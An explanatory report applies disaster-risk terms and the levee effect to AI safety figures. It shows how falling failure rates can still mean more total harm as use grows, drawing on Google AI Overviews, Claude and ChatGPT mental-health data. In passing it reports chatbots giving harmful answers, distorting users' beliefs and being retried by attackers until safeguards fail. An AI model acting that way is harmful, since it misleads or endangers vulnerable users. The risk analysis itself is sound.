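# Stating the residual risk of an AI system at the scale of its use

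## What do hazard, exposure, vulnerability and residual risk mean?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For an AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent that operates software on someone's behalf, the safeguards include training the model to refuse some requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and staff who monitor use. None of these stops every failure. A developer can describe the remaining risk as a rate, such as the share of conversations in which the system gives dangerous advice, or as a total, such as the harm expected from all conversations in a year. The rate and the total can move in opposite directions. If the failure rate halves while the number of conversations quadruples, the number of failures in a year doubles.

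Researchers who study floods, storms and earthquakes faced this difficulty long before chatbots existed, and they have a fairly settled vocabulary for it. AI researchers and regulators have adopted some of that vocabulary, but seldom all of it.

### The United Nations definitions

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) keeps the standard glossary of disaster risk terms, which the General Assembly adopted in February 2017. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines disaster risk as the loss of life, injury and damage to assets that a system, society or community could suffer within a specific period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". Risk therefore applies to a population over a period of time. For example, the disaster risk from a river is the loss that the town beside it could suffer in a year or a century, rather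 than a property of the river itself.

UNDRR's *Hazard* (2017) defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm, and describes it partly by its intensity and frequency. The entry covers dam failures and transport accidents as well as storms, and PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a page on UNDRR's public information site, adds "cyberhazards", so the term can apply to software. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) defines exposure as the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets located where a hazard can strike. Its simplest measure is a count of the people or the types of assets in the area. Vulnerability, in UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017), covers the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people or assets more susceptible to the hazard. Capacity, in UNDRR's *Capacity* (2017), covers the strengths and resources, such as infrastructure,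 skills and leadership, that a community can use to manage and reduce the risk.

Exposure can determine whether a severe hazard does any harm. PreventionWeb's *Exposure* compares Lekima and Haiyan, two Category 5 typhoons that crossed the north-west Pacific within weeks of each other in 2013. Lekima, with winds of about 240 kilometres per hour, had no impact on people or assets because nobody was in its path. Haiyan, with winds of 315 kilometres per hour, affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties. The difference in wind speed cannot account for so large a difference in harm.

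The UN glossary defines residual risk as the disaster risk that remains even when effective measures to reduce it are in place, and for which a society must maintain emergency and recovery services. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* defines it more narrowly, as the risk that nobody can effectively reduce. The glossary's definition suits AI better because a developer can often reduce the remaining risk further, by making the system refuse more requests or releasing it to fewer people, and chooses where to stop.

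The popular short form of all this is an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

It is a simplification, and capacity has already dropped out of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply the equation to AI but call it "notional" and explain that the multiplication sign only indicates interaction. They also offer a longer version that divides the product by the ability to cope. For numerical work, disaster modellers use something more explicit. One such formula, which appears in *Multi-Hazard Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Damage Prediction* (2025), first computes the damage from an event site by site:

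Damage = the sum, over all sites, of Exposure(site) × f(Hazard(site))

and then multiplies the damage by the probability that the event occurs. The function f turns the intensity of the hazard at a site, say the depth of the water, into damage per unit of whatever stands there. Vulnerability therefore sits in the shape of f, and two metres of water may do far more than twice the damage of one. What the short equation gets right is that a site with nothing on it adds nothing to the total, and that a fall in one factor can be outweighed by a rise in another.

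### The levee example

Suppose 10,000 people live behind a levee, and each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of a flood that gets past it. Engineers raise the levee, and the chance falls to 1 in 500. Over the following decades, people build more houses on the protected land, until 80,000 people live there. For simplicity, assume that any flood that gets past the levee reaches everyone behind it.

| | Before | After |
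|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood in a year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| People behind the levee | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Expected number flooded per year | 100 | 160 |

The levee has cut each resident's yearly chance of being flooded to a fifth of what it was, but the expected number of people flooded per year has risen by 60% because the population has grown. If the population had stayed below 50,000, the expected number would have fallen.

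The residents would not learn any of this from experience. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from UNISDR (now UNDRR), explains that a figure such as "1 in 500" is an average over a long run of years, so the floods do not come at regular intervals. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one flood is about 26% behind the old levee and about 6% behind the new one. Most people who spend thirty years behind the new levee will conclude that the problem is solved, and the few who do see a flood will see it reach 80,000 people.

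Hydrologists call this pattern the levee effect. Flood protection makes floods rarer, more people and property gather behind it, and this growth cancels some or all of the reduction in risk.

It is less clear how often this growth cancels the entire reduction in flood risk. Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues (2018), in *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences*, review the Dutch case, where the urban area that a flood could reach grew six-fold during the twentieth century while the country strengthened its defences. On their account, flood risk still fell, though the growth offset part of the decline. The growth also brought economic benefits that were part of the reason for building the defences. Towns grow without levees too, which makes the cause hard to isolate. For the United States, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban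 expansion within the floodplains* combines thousands of levee records with about 70 years of land-cover data and reports that building sped up more on levee-protected floodplains than in the surrounding areas. Its explanation is that people came to regard the land as safer, which is plausible, but land-cover data don't record what people believed.

For the arithmetic it makes no difference why the 70,000 newcomers came. The cause matters to whoever must decide what to do about them.

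Protection can change vulnerability as well as exposure. In surveys in north-eastern Italy that Di Baldassarre and colleagues describe, residents rated their agreement with statements about local flood works on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 4.49 for the statement that the works give people a feeling of safety and 3.92 for the statement that they eliminate the possibility of serious damage. People who believe serious damage is impossible have little reason to prepare for it. But studies in Germany and France found that households in protected areas sometimes took more precautions than households in unprotected ones. In Germany, they were also more likely to have flood insurance because of how the German insurance system works. Few researchers have studied how protection affects preparedness, and the evidence for this part of the levee effect is thinner than the evidence on building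 in protected areas.

### The same terms for an AI system

Definitions of AI risk mostly come from product safety, where risk has two parts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm that arises from developing, deploying or using AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives nearly the same definition, based on ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many international product-safety standards. Neither definition explicitly includes exposure.

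This is not a mistake, since exposure can be counted in the probability (the chance that somebody comes to harm) or in the severity (how many people do). But a reader who sees only the finished probability cannot tell whether it refers to one conversation, one user or a year of worldwide use. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for monitoring AI risk over time, states that a model's risk is not fixed and may change when the conditions of deployment change. Loose vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reports that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the fields these words come from distinguish between them.

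These terms are easier to remember with an everyday example, such as an assistant that answers questions about medicines and sometimes gets them wrong.

| Term | Behind a levee | An assistant that answers questions about medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Flood water, how deep and how often | A wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, and how often the assistant produces one |
| Exposure | People and buildings on the floodplain | People who take medicines on the strength of its answers, and how often they do |
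| Vulnerability | Weak houses, residents who cannot leave quickly | Patients whose illness leaves little margin for error, users who never check |
| Capacity | Warnings, rescue services, rebuilding funds | Pharmacists, poison helplines, a developer that can find and fix the error quickly |
| Residual risk | Floods that still get past the levee | Harm from wrong answers that still get past the safeguards |

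The frequency in the first row is the failure rate, which is the share of interactions in which a defined harmful failure occurs. An interaction is one counted unit of use, which might be a message, a conversation, a week of one person's use or a task that an agent carries out. The rate has to include its unit, because failure in 1 of 10,000 messages is a different rate from failure in 1 of 10,000 conversations. People other than the user can also be exposed, such as a daughter whose father asks about her antibiotic.

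Hendrycks and Mazeika use the terms differently. They say that research on robustness, meaning a system's ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability, which places vulnerability largely in the AI system. In this report, vulnerability is a property of the people and organisations that a failure reaches. That is closer to the UN usage, and some AI risk research already uses the word this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, collected ratings of how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each of 24 AI risks. These ratings are judgements on a five-point scale, so they can't be multiplied by a failure rate to get a number of injuries, but they do reflect that the same risk can be more serious for some sectors than for others.

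Exposure and vulnerability can grow in three ways while the assistant's failure rate stays the same or falls. One is that more people ask about their medicines, or the same people ask more often. Deployment scale is the amount of use over a stated period, in a stated unit. It corresponds to the number of people behind the levee.

Another is integration, which is how many other systems the AI system can read, change or act through. If a clinic connects the assistant to its prescribing software, a wrong dose that used to appear on a screen can go straight onto a prescription, even if the number of questions stays the same.

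The last is dependence, or how far people and organisations have lost the ability to do the task without the system. The same error will do more harm in a clinic that no longer has a pharmacist to check the answers. UNISDR gives the parallel of geomagnetic storms, which have always occurred but now pose a greater risk because modern societies depend on energy and telecommunications networks that the storms can damage.

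All three can also shrink. Users may learn which answers to check, and a clinic can disconnect the software.

### Where the comparison is loose

Most AI failures reach one user at a time, whereas a flood reaches everyone behind the levee on the same day. In the levee example, 160 people per year is the average for a flood that reaches 80,000 people about once in 500 years and nobody in the other years. For the medication assistant, it would more likely mean about 160 separate people harmed every year, in different places, many of them unaware of the cause. PreventionWeb distinguishes intensive risk, from rare events with a high impact, from extensive risk, from frequent and localised losses "that are often hidden". Most harm from wrong medication advice would be extensive. The expected total is then a good guide to what will happen in a given year, but the harm is harder to notice because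 it doesn't happen all at once.

There are exceptions, because many products run on the same few underlying models, and a fault in one model can appear in every product built on it at once. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of environmental harms from AI, lists this reliance on a few foundation models among the ways damage can spread between previously unconnected systems. Similarly, a faulty update to the medication assistant would expose every user to the new error at once, and the risk would be much more like that of a flood.

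The flood comparison also fits AI less well because control is divided differently. Typically a public authority builds the levee, while households, builders and local planners decide who lives behind it. With AI, one company often controls both the safeguards and much of the use. It trains the model and sets the filters, and it also sets the price, opens the service to new countries and decides which other products to connect. The company therefore partly plans the growth in exposure, and it has usage records, while flood engineers have no comparable data on future house-building. This is less true where a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, or where other firms build products on it, since the developer may then know little about how many people a failure could reach.

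Hazard and exposure are also less separate for an AI system than for a flood. Moving more people onto a floodplain does not usually make the river rise more often. But new users of an assistant bring new questions, perhaps about rarer drugs or in languages the model handles poorly, so the failure rate can change as the audience grows. Multiplying the old rate by the new number of users may therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low.

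The levee table still works as a test for any published claim about an AI system's safety. A company might announce that its assistant now gives dangerous medication advice one-fifth as often as before. That is only the first row of the table, and a reader cannot work out the last row from it alone. A risk statement is a published claim about how much risk remains from an AI system. What must it say for a reader to know the total?

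## How does total risk change when each interaction gets safer but use grows?

To get from a failure rate to a total, a reader needs two more numbers: how many interactions there are in the period, and how much harm an average failure does. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm:

Expected harm = N × p × s

N is the number of interactions in a stated period, p is the failure rate, and s is the average harm per failure, in a unit that suits the harm, such as days of illness or dollars lost. Each interaction causes p × s of harm on average, and averages add, so N interactions cause N × p × s on average. In the terms of the levee comparison, N is the exposure, p is how often the hazard occurs, and s combines the seriousness of the failure with the vulnerability of whoever it reaches.

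Several researchers use a version of this formula. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) omits s and multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate to get an expected number of failures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from people who use AI for cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks per year by their chance of success and by the harm per success.

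Broadwater calls the product a first-order approximation and says it assumes independent failures under fixed conditions. The expected total doesn't require independence, because expected values add even when failures share a cause. The assumption of fixed conditions matters much more, because growth in use tends to change those conditions.

### Break-even growth

Suppose that an improvement multiplies the failure rate by r, so that r = 0.2 means a fall of 80%. Over the same period, use grows by a factor of g. If s stays the same, the new total is

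(g × N) × (r × p) × s = (g × r) × the old total

The total rises whenever g × r is more than 1, or equivalently when g is more than 1/r. We can call 1/r the break-even growth, because growth in use by this factor exactly cancels the fall in the failure rate. After a 10% fall in the failure rate, use can grow by only 11% before the total is back where it started. After a 50% fall, use can double. Going from a 98% fall to a 99% fall doubles the break-even growth, from 50-fold to 100-fold.

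Suppose an assistant fails seriously in 10 of every million conversations and handles 10 million conversations a day, so it produces 100 serious failures a day. A year later it fails in only 2 of every million conversations but handles 80 million a day, so it produces 160. The failure rate has fallen to a fifth, so the break-even growth in use is fivefold. Because use has grown eightfold, daily failures have risen by 60%. The proportions are the same as in the levee example, with conversations in place of residents.

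The outcome depends entirely on how much use grows:

| Growth in use | Conversations per day | Serious failures per day at 2 per million | Change from 100 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 20 | −80% |
| 2 times | 20 million | 40 | −60% |
| 4 times | 40 million | 80 | −20% |
| 5 times | 50 million | 100 | None |
| 8 times | 80 million | 160 | +60% |
| 20 times | 200 million | 400 | +300% |

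Is eightfold growth in a year realistic? According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the company processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about seven times as many as a year earlier. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are a poor substitute for N because one agent task can use far more of them than a short chat. The token count can therefore grow much faster than the number of interactions. Still, the figure suggests that use of a large AI service can grow several-fold within a year.

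The total also depends on timing, because a failure rate often falls in a single step, when the developer releases a new model, while use grows gradually. If the assistant's failure rate dropped to 2 per million on the first day of the year and use then grew at a constant percentage rate to eight times its starting level, daily failures would drop from 100 to 20 at once. They would return to 100 after about nine months and reach 160 at the end of the year, averaging about 67 a day over the year. A company could correctly announce in January that daily failures had fallen, but the announcement would be out of date by December.

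An individual user's risk may fall or rise, depending on where the growth comes from. At the old failure rate, somebody who has one conversation a day with the assistant has about a 0.36% chance of at least one serious failure in a year. At the new rate, that chance falls to about 0.07% if use grows because eight times as many people each have one conversation a day, but rises to about 0.58% if the same people each have eight. The assistant produces 160 failures a day in both cases.

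### What counts as a failure, and out of how many interactions?

Companies seldom publish the figures needed for this calculation, but a rough version is possible for AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google puts above its search results. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that the startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a standard test of factual questions, once in October and again in February, after Google had moved to a newer model. The share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%, so r is 0.6 and the break-even growth is about 1.67. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and a service of that size is unlikely to have grown by two-thirds in four months. So the total number of wrong answers probably fell, unless Google began showing AI Overviews on many more searches.

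The article also gives a total of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. It gets this by applying the 9% error rate to all 5 trillion searches, which gives about 51 million an hour. But many searches produce no AI Overview, so N is too large. Google disputes p, objecting that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. Mistakes in the test would also affect the comparison over time. If they accounted for 3 percentage points of the error rate in both months, the true rate would have fallen from 12% to 6%, and break-even growth would be a factor of 2.

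A broader definition of failure reverses the result. Oumi also checked whether an AI Overview's linked websites fully supported its answer. Among correct answers, the share without full support rose from 37% to 56%. If an answer fails whenever it is wrong or lacks full support, the failure rate was about 46% in October and 60% in February. The total would then have risen even if use had not grown. A correct answer without full support is less serious than a wrong answer, but it is harder for a reader to check than a fully supported one.

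Broadwater found that the definition of failure also makes a large difference when comparing models. The test collected 100 answers to each of 90 safety benchmark prompts from Gemma, a small model from Google, and from GPT-OSS, one from OpenAI. When only harmful answers counted as failures, Gemma's expected total was 5,361 per 100,000 queries and GPT-OSS's was 1,262, or about 4 to 1. When Broadwater also counted cases where the model should have refused but did not, the totals were 19,504 and 1,715, or about 11 to 1.

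These totals apply to 100,000 queries like the ones in the test. Multiplying the same rates by all of a general assistant's traffic would greatly overestimate the number of failures, because most people don't send queries like these. The failure rate and the number of interactions have to refer to the same kind of interaction.

### When one failure is too many

For some failures, such as an assistant giving a would-be attacker real help with a biological weapon, a single case would be a disaster. For these failures, the chance of at least one in the period is often more useful than the expected number.

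The chance that one interaction passes without a failure is 1 − p. If failures are independent and p is the same each time, the chance that all N interactions pass is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is very small, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, and the formula becomes

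Chance of at least one failure ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

Suppose that the chance of failure per interaction, p, is one in a trillion and that the number of interactions in a year, N, is a trillion. The expected number of failures, Np, is then 1, and the chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

| Interactions per year, at p = 1 in a trillion | Expected failures (Np) | Chance of at least one |
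|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 63% |
| 3 trillion | 3 | 95% |
| 10 trillion | 10 | 99.995% |

In the first two rows, the two measures are nearly equal. After that, the chance of at least one failure flattens out towards 100%, while the expected number of failures keeps rising in proportion to use, because a second or third failure in the same year adds to the expected number but doesn't affect whether there was at least one. When Np is 1, there is about a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Growth from 1 trillion to 10 trillion interactions multiplies the expected harm by ten but raises the chance of at least one failure only from 63% to nearly 100%.

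Break-even growth is the same for both measures, because both depend on N and p only through their product. If the failure rate falls to a fifth of its previous level, the chance of at least one failure rises only if use grows more than fivefold. By the same formula, a developer would need a failure rate below about 1 in 100 trillion to keep the chance of a failure below 1% in a year with a trillion interactions.

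The formula assumes that failures are independent and equally likely in every interaction. Failures that share a cause tend to cluster, which makes the chance of at least one lower than the formula gives but makes bad years worse. If the probability varies between interactions, the average can be used for p as long as every probability is small. In the simulated deployments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), the overall chance of a failure could be high even when no single query was likely to cause one.

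People can easily confuse the chance of harm in one interaction with the chance of harm over a year. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare this with an ambiguous forecast of a 40% chance of rain. If 40% is the chance at any given moment, it will almost certainly rain at some point that day, but if it is the chance for the whole day, the day will probably stay dry. They warn that companies may choose whichever interpretation suits them, and recommend asking for estimates under more than one.

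Gasiola and colleagues also point out that a rare disaster can have the same expected harm as small losses every year, as with the levee. A regulator who looked only at expected harm might therefore classify the possible disaster as minimal.

### Why the total may not grow in proportion to use

So far, p and s have stayed the same while N grew. In practice, growth brings in different people who ask for different things.

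*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how the rate of one kind of failure varies by topic. The study used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. The classifiers flagged about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as moderate or severe, but fewer than 1% of conversations about software development.

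The effect on a total can be large. For example, a hypothetical chatbot has 8 million conversations a day about software, with a 1% failure rate, and 2 million about relationships, with an 8% failure rate. Its use then doubles.

| | Software conversations | Relationship conversations | Flagged conversations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 million | 2 million | 240,000 |
| Use doubles, all growth in software | 18 million | 2 million | 340,000 |
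| Use doubles, all growth in relationships | 8 million | 12 million | 1,040,000 |

When use doubles, the number of flagged conversations rises by only 42% if the new conversations are about software, but more than quadruples if they are about relationships. Suppose the developer also halves the failure rate for both topics. With the growth in relationship conversations, there would still be 520,000 flagged conversations a day. The overall failure rate would rise from 2.4% to 2.6%, because a larger share of conversations would be about relationships, where the assistant fails more often.

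There is some evidence of a shift like this in real use. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations on the six riskiest topics became more common. The rate of flagged conversations also rose within those topics, so the change in topics explains only part of the overall increase. They can't say what caused the rest. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

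Totals that apply one service's failure rate to another call for caution. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and they estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. This estimate is a useful indication of size, but it depends on the other chatbot having similar users, topics and behaviour, and they expect rates to vary a lot between companies. It is also a count of conversations with the potential for harm, so it corresponds to N × p, and s is still unknown.

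The average harm per failure can rise or fall as use grows. The first users of an assistant that answers questions about medicines might be people with serious illnesses who take many drugs. Total harm will grow more slowly than the number of failures if healthy people start using it to ask about painkillers, and faster if a hospital starts recommending it to frail patients.

People often estimate s by averaging over all users, but the formula needs an average over failures. The two differ if the people who would be hurt most also get more wrong answers. For example, suppose 1 in 10 conversations is with a patient who would lose 10 days to illness after a wrong answer, and everyone else would lose 1 day. If wrong answers are equally likely for everyone, the average harm is 1.9 days per failure. If these patients ask harder questions and get wrong answers three times as often, they account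 for a quarter of the failures, and the average harm is 3.25 days. In Sharma and colleagues' data, signs of potential harm and signs that the harm had happened were both more common in conversations with more vulnerable users.

Deliberate misuse also breaks the proportion, because N is then the number of attempts by attackers. If a million new people start using an assistant for recipes, the number of attempted cyberattacks need not change. But an attacker whose request fails can try again. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would succeed about 7% of the time. Halving that rate would cut the chance of success in 10 attempts to about 29%, but an attacker could get back to 50% by making about 20 attempts,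 which may take very little extra effort.

For this reason, models of misuse count attackers separately. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), yearly harm depends on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Anterola and colleagues add a multiplier for how a developer releases the model. It is 1 for a model the public can access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for a model only selected customers can use, and possibly more than 1 for a model anybody can download, because people can remove the safety features. They chose these values for illustration, and they say the evidence on how much release conditions matter is the weakest part of their model.

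### Benefits grow with use too

A developer could reasonably object that all this ignores the benefits. If people gain from most conversations, more conversations mean more gains, and a growing number of failures may be an acceptable price. Let b be the average benefit of an interaction, in the same unit as the harm. Then

Net benefit = N × (b − p × s)

As long as b is larger than p × s, more use increases the net benefit, even though it also increases the total harm.

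Suppose an average conversation with the assistant from the earlier example is worth 10 cents to the user, and a serious failure does $5,000 in harm. At the start, the assistant produces $1 million in benefits and $500,000 in harm a day, for a net benefit of $500,000. A year later, it produces $8 million in benefits and $800,000 in harm a day, for a net benefit of $7.2 million. Total daily harm has risen by 60%, and net benefit has risen more than fourteenfold.

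On these numbers, it would be strange to argue that the company should have kept the old assistant and its smaller audience. But there are still 160 failures a day, and a hospital that treats the people affected needs to know how many to expect, which the $7.2 million doesn't show. The people who gain also may not be the people who get hurt. Estimating b takes separate evidence, which is often weaker than the evidence on failures. Later conversations could be worth less than early ones, because the people who benefit most from a new tool may well start using it first. In the example, each conversation at the new failure rate carries an expected harm of 1 cent, so extra conversations add to the net benefit only if they are worth more than a cent each.

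Some of the harm that happens through an AI system would have happened without it. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a medicine from an assistant might have got a wrong answer from a web search. Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that attackers would have caused without AI, which leaves the additional harm. This is the right number for judging what the AI system changed, but it can be small or even negative while the total number of people harmed through the system is large. Anyone publishing a figure therefore has to make clear whether it refers to additional or total harm.

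Deciding whether to deploy a system takes more information than a risk statement contains. Anterola and colleagues say that their calculation of expected harm "does not determine release decisions". Similarly, Gasiola and colleagues argue that expected risk alone cannot explain how the EU's AI Act classifies systems, because the Act also takes account of a system's purpose and the costs of regulating it. For example, the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical and safety purposes. A system could make the same mistakes equally often in a banned use and an exempt one, and the Act would still treat the two differently because of their purposes.

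## What do ChatGPT's mental-health figures show about rates and totals?

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week, and of how much it had reduced the chatbot's bad responses to them. The rate of bad responses fell by more than half while the number of users kept growing. The estimates leave out one figure needed to calculate the total number of bad responses.

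OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has figures for three kinds of conversation:

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them twice.

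To get these shares, OpenAI wrote guides that describe the signs of each problem and the responses it wants from the model, then looked for the signs in real use. It calls the results an initial analysis and gives no sample size. It judged the model's responses against the same guides, counting a response as non-compliant if it did not fully match the desired behaviour. This presumably covers anything from reinforcing a delusion to leaving out a helpline number.

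OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, reduced the rate of non-compliant responses in real use by 65% to 80%, compared with the version of GPT-5 that it had released ten weeks earlier. It also tested the update in two other ways. Clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones, and an automated grader scored the model on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations for each problem. The automated scores rose from 27% to 92% compliant for psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Those scores convert into falls in the failure rate as follows:

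| Fall in bad responses | Real use | Clinicians' ratings | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 94% |

The break-even growth for psychosis and mania is therefore about 2.9 times on the real-use figure, 1.6 times on the clinicians' ratings and 9 times on the automated tests. The clinicians' ratings use a different baseline, the older model GPT-4o, so that column is not directly comparable with the others. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. The real-use column is the relevant one for a total, but OpenAI published the least detail about it.

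### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the reported numbers a lot. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose that 700 of every million users actually show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and that a detector finds 630 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users, that adds 999 people, and the reported share is 0.16%. If it wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000, that adds 100 people, and the reported share is 0.07%, even though the number of people in crisis is the same. OpenAI has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases, and it did not publish the number of false alarms or missed cases.

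The 65% fall is probably more reliable than the 0.07% figure. If OpenAI uses the same detector before and after an update, the false alarms are mostly ordinary chats in which neither version of the model does anything wrong. They lower both failure rates by about the same proportion, so the percentage change between the rates changes little. This no longer holds if the detector changes, and OpenAI says that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

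### Users, messages and weeks

One in 667 users had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but only one in 2,000 messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A company could make the problem look smaller by quoting the second figure. That figure is lower, even though it includes implicit signs as well as explicit ones, because most messages from people in crisis are about something else.

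The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies the user figures to the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. This gives 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

Converting the message rate to a total requires the average number of messages per user. If it is 25 a week, 800 million users send 20 billion messages, of which 10 million contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. That is an average of at most about eight for each of the 1.2 million people, because some of the 10 million come from people whose signs were only implicit. At 50 messages a week, both message totals would double, but the number of people would still be 1.2 million.

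The user figure also depends on how much people use ChatGPT. Someone who sends a hundred messages a week has more chances to show signs of distress than someone who sends one. If existing users send more messages, the share of users who show these signs can rise even though the share of messages that contain them stays the same.

A weekly figure also doesn't determine the yearly total. If 1.2 million people have these conversations each week, the yearly total is 1.2 million if they are always the same people and about 62 million if they are different people every week. The true number must lie between the two, but the weekly share isn't enough to work out where. A health service would plan very differently for the two cases.

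Some failures also can't be seen in a single message or conversation, so counting failures one message at a time would miss many of them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but worrying after an earlier chat. OpenAI now has a model write short notes on such warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern.

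### How much has use grown?

Reports in autumn 2026 gave different figures for ChatGPT's audience. Digital Trends, citing an October Wall Street Journal article, reported more than 900 million weekly users. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI put the figure at more than 1.2 billion at a briefing on 2 December.

The two figures come from different dates. OpenAI announced the 900 million in February 2026, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and journalists were still quoting it in the autumn. The 1 billion that OpenAI gave in June can also be confusing because, as Mediasat points out, it was a count of monthly users. A monthly count is normally higher than a weekly one because it includes more occasional users.

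*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, lists the weekly user counts OpenAI has announced, in order. The last two columns below show each count multiplied by the October 2025 shares.

| Date | Weekly users | At 0.15% (suicidal planning or intent) | At 0.07% (psychosis or mania) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 1.35 million | 630,000 |
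| End of August 2026 | 1 billion | 1.5 million | 700,000 |
| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.8 million | 840,000 |

Only the first row combines a share and a user count from the same month. The other rows assume that people who joined later are as likely to be in distress as earlier users, and OpenAI has said that its estimates may change materially as its users' behaviour changes.

Weekly users have therefore grown by a factor of about 1.5 since the disclosure. With a 65% cut in the failure rate, the number of non-compliant responses would be 0.35 × 1.5, or about 53%, of what it was before, if nothing else had changed. For emotional reliance, where the cut was about 80%, it would be about 30%. ChatGPT had between 700 million and 800 million weekly users in August 2025, when OpenAI released the version it used for comparison. Weekly users may therefore have grown by a factor of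 up to 1.7 since that release, in which case a 65% cut would leave about 60% of the earlier total.

On these figures the total fell, even though more people in distress were using ChatGPT. To cancel a 65% cut, use would have had to grow about 2.9 times, to about 2.3 billion weekly users. ChatGPT is still far from that, but it has sometimes grown very quickly. In *OpenAI*, an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead, Kantrowitz reports that weekly users grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in 60 days. At that rate, they would pass 2.3 billion in about seven more months. OpenAI's figure in December was still "more than 1.2 billion", though, so growth may have slowed.

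The assumption that nothing else changed is strong. Users may each send more messages or bring up their mental health more often, as Sharma and colleagues found some Claude users did. The total would return to its old level if these two changes together multiplied the number of sensitive messages per user by about 1.9. OpenAI has also replaced the model since, so the 65% describes a version of ChatGPT that most people no longer use.

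### The missing failure rate

All of these results are proportions of an earlier total that OpenAI did not publish. It gave the percentage by which the failure rate in real use fell, but not the rate before or after. The table below shows what the 65% cut would mean for three possible starting rates. It assumes 25 messages per user, which gives 10 million messages a week that show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and one response to each message.

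| Assumed failure rate before the update | Bad responses per week before | After the 65% cut | After the cut, with 1.5 times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 350,000 | 525,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 35,000 | 52,500 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 3,500 | 5,250 |

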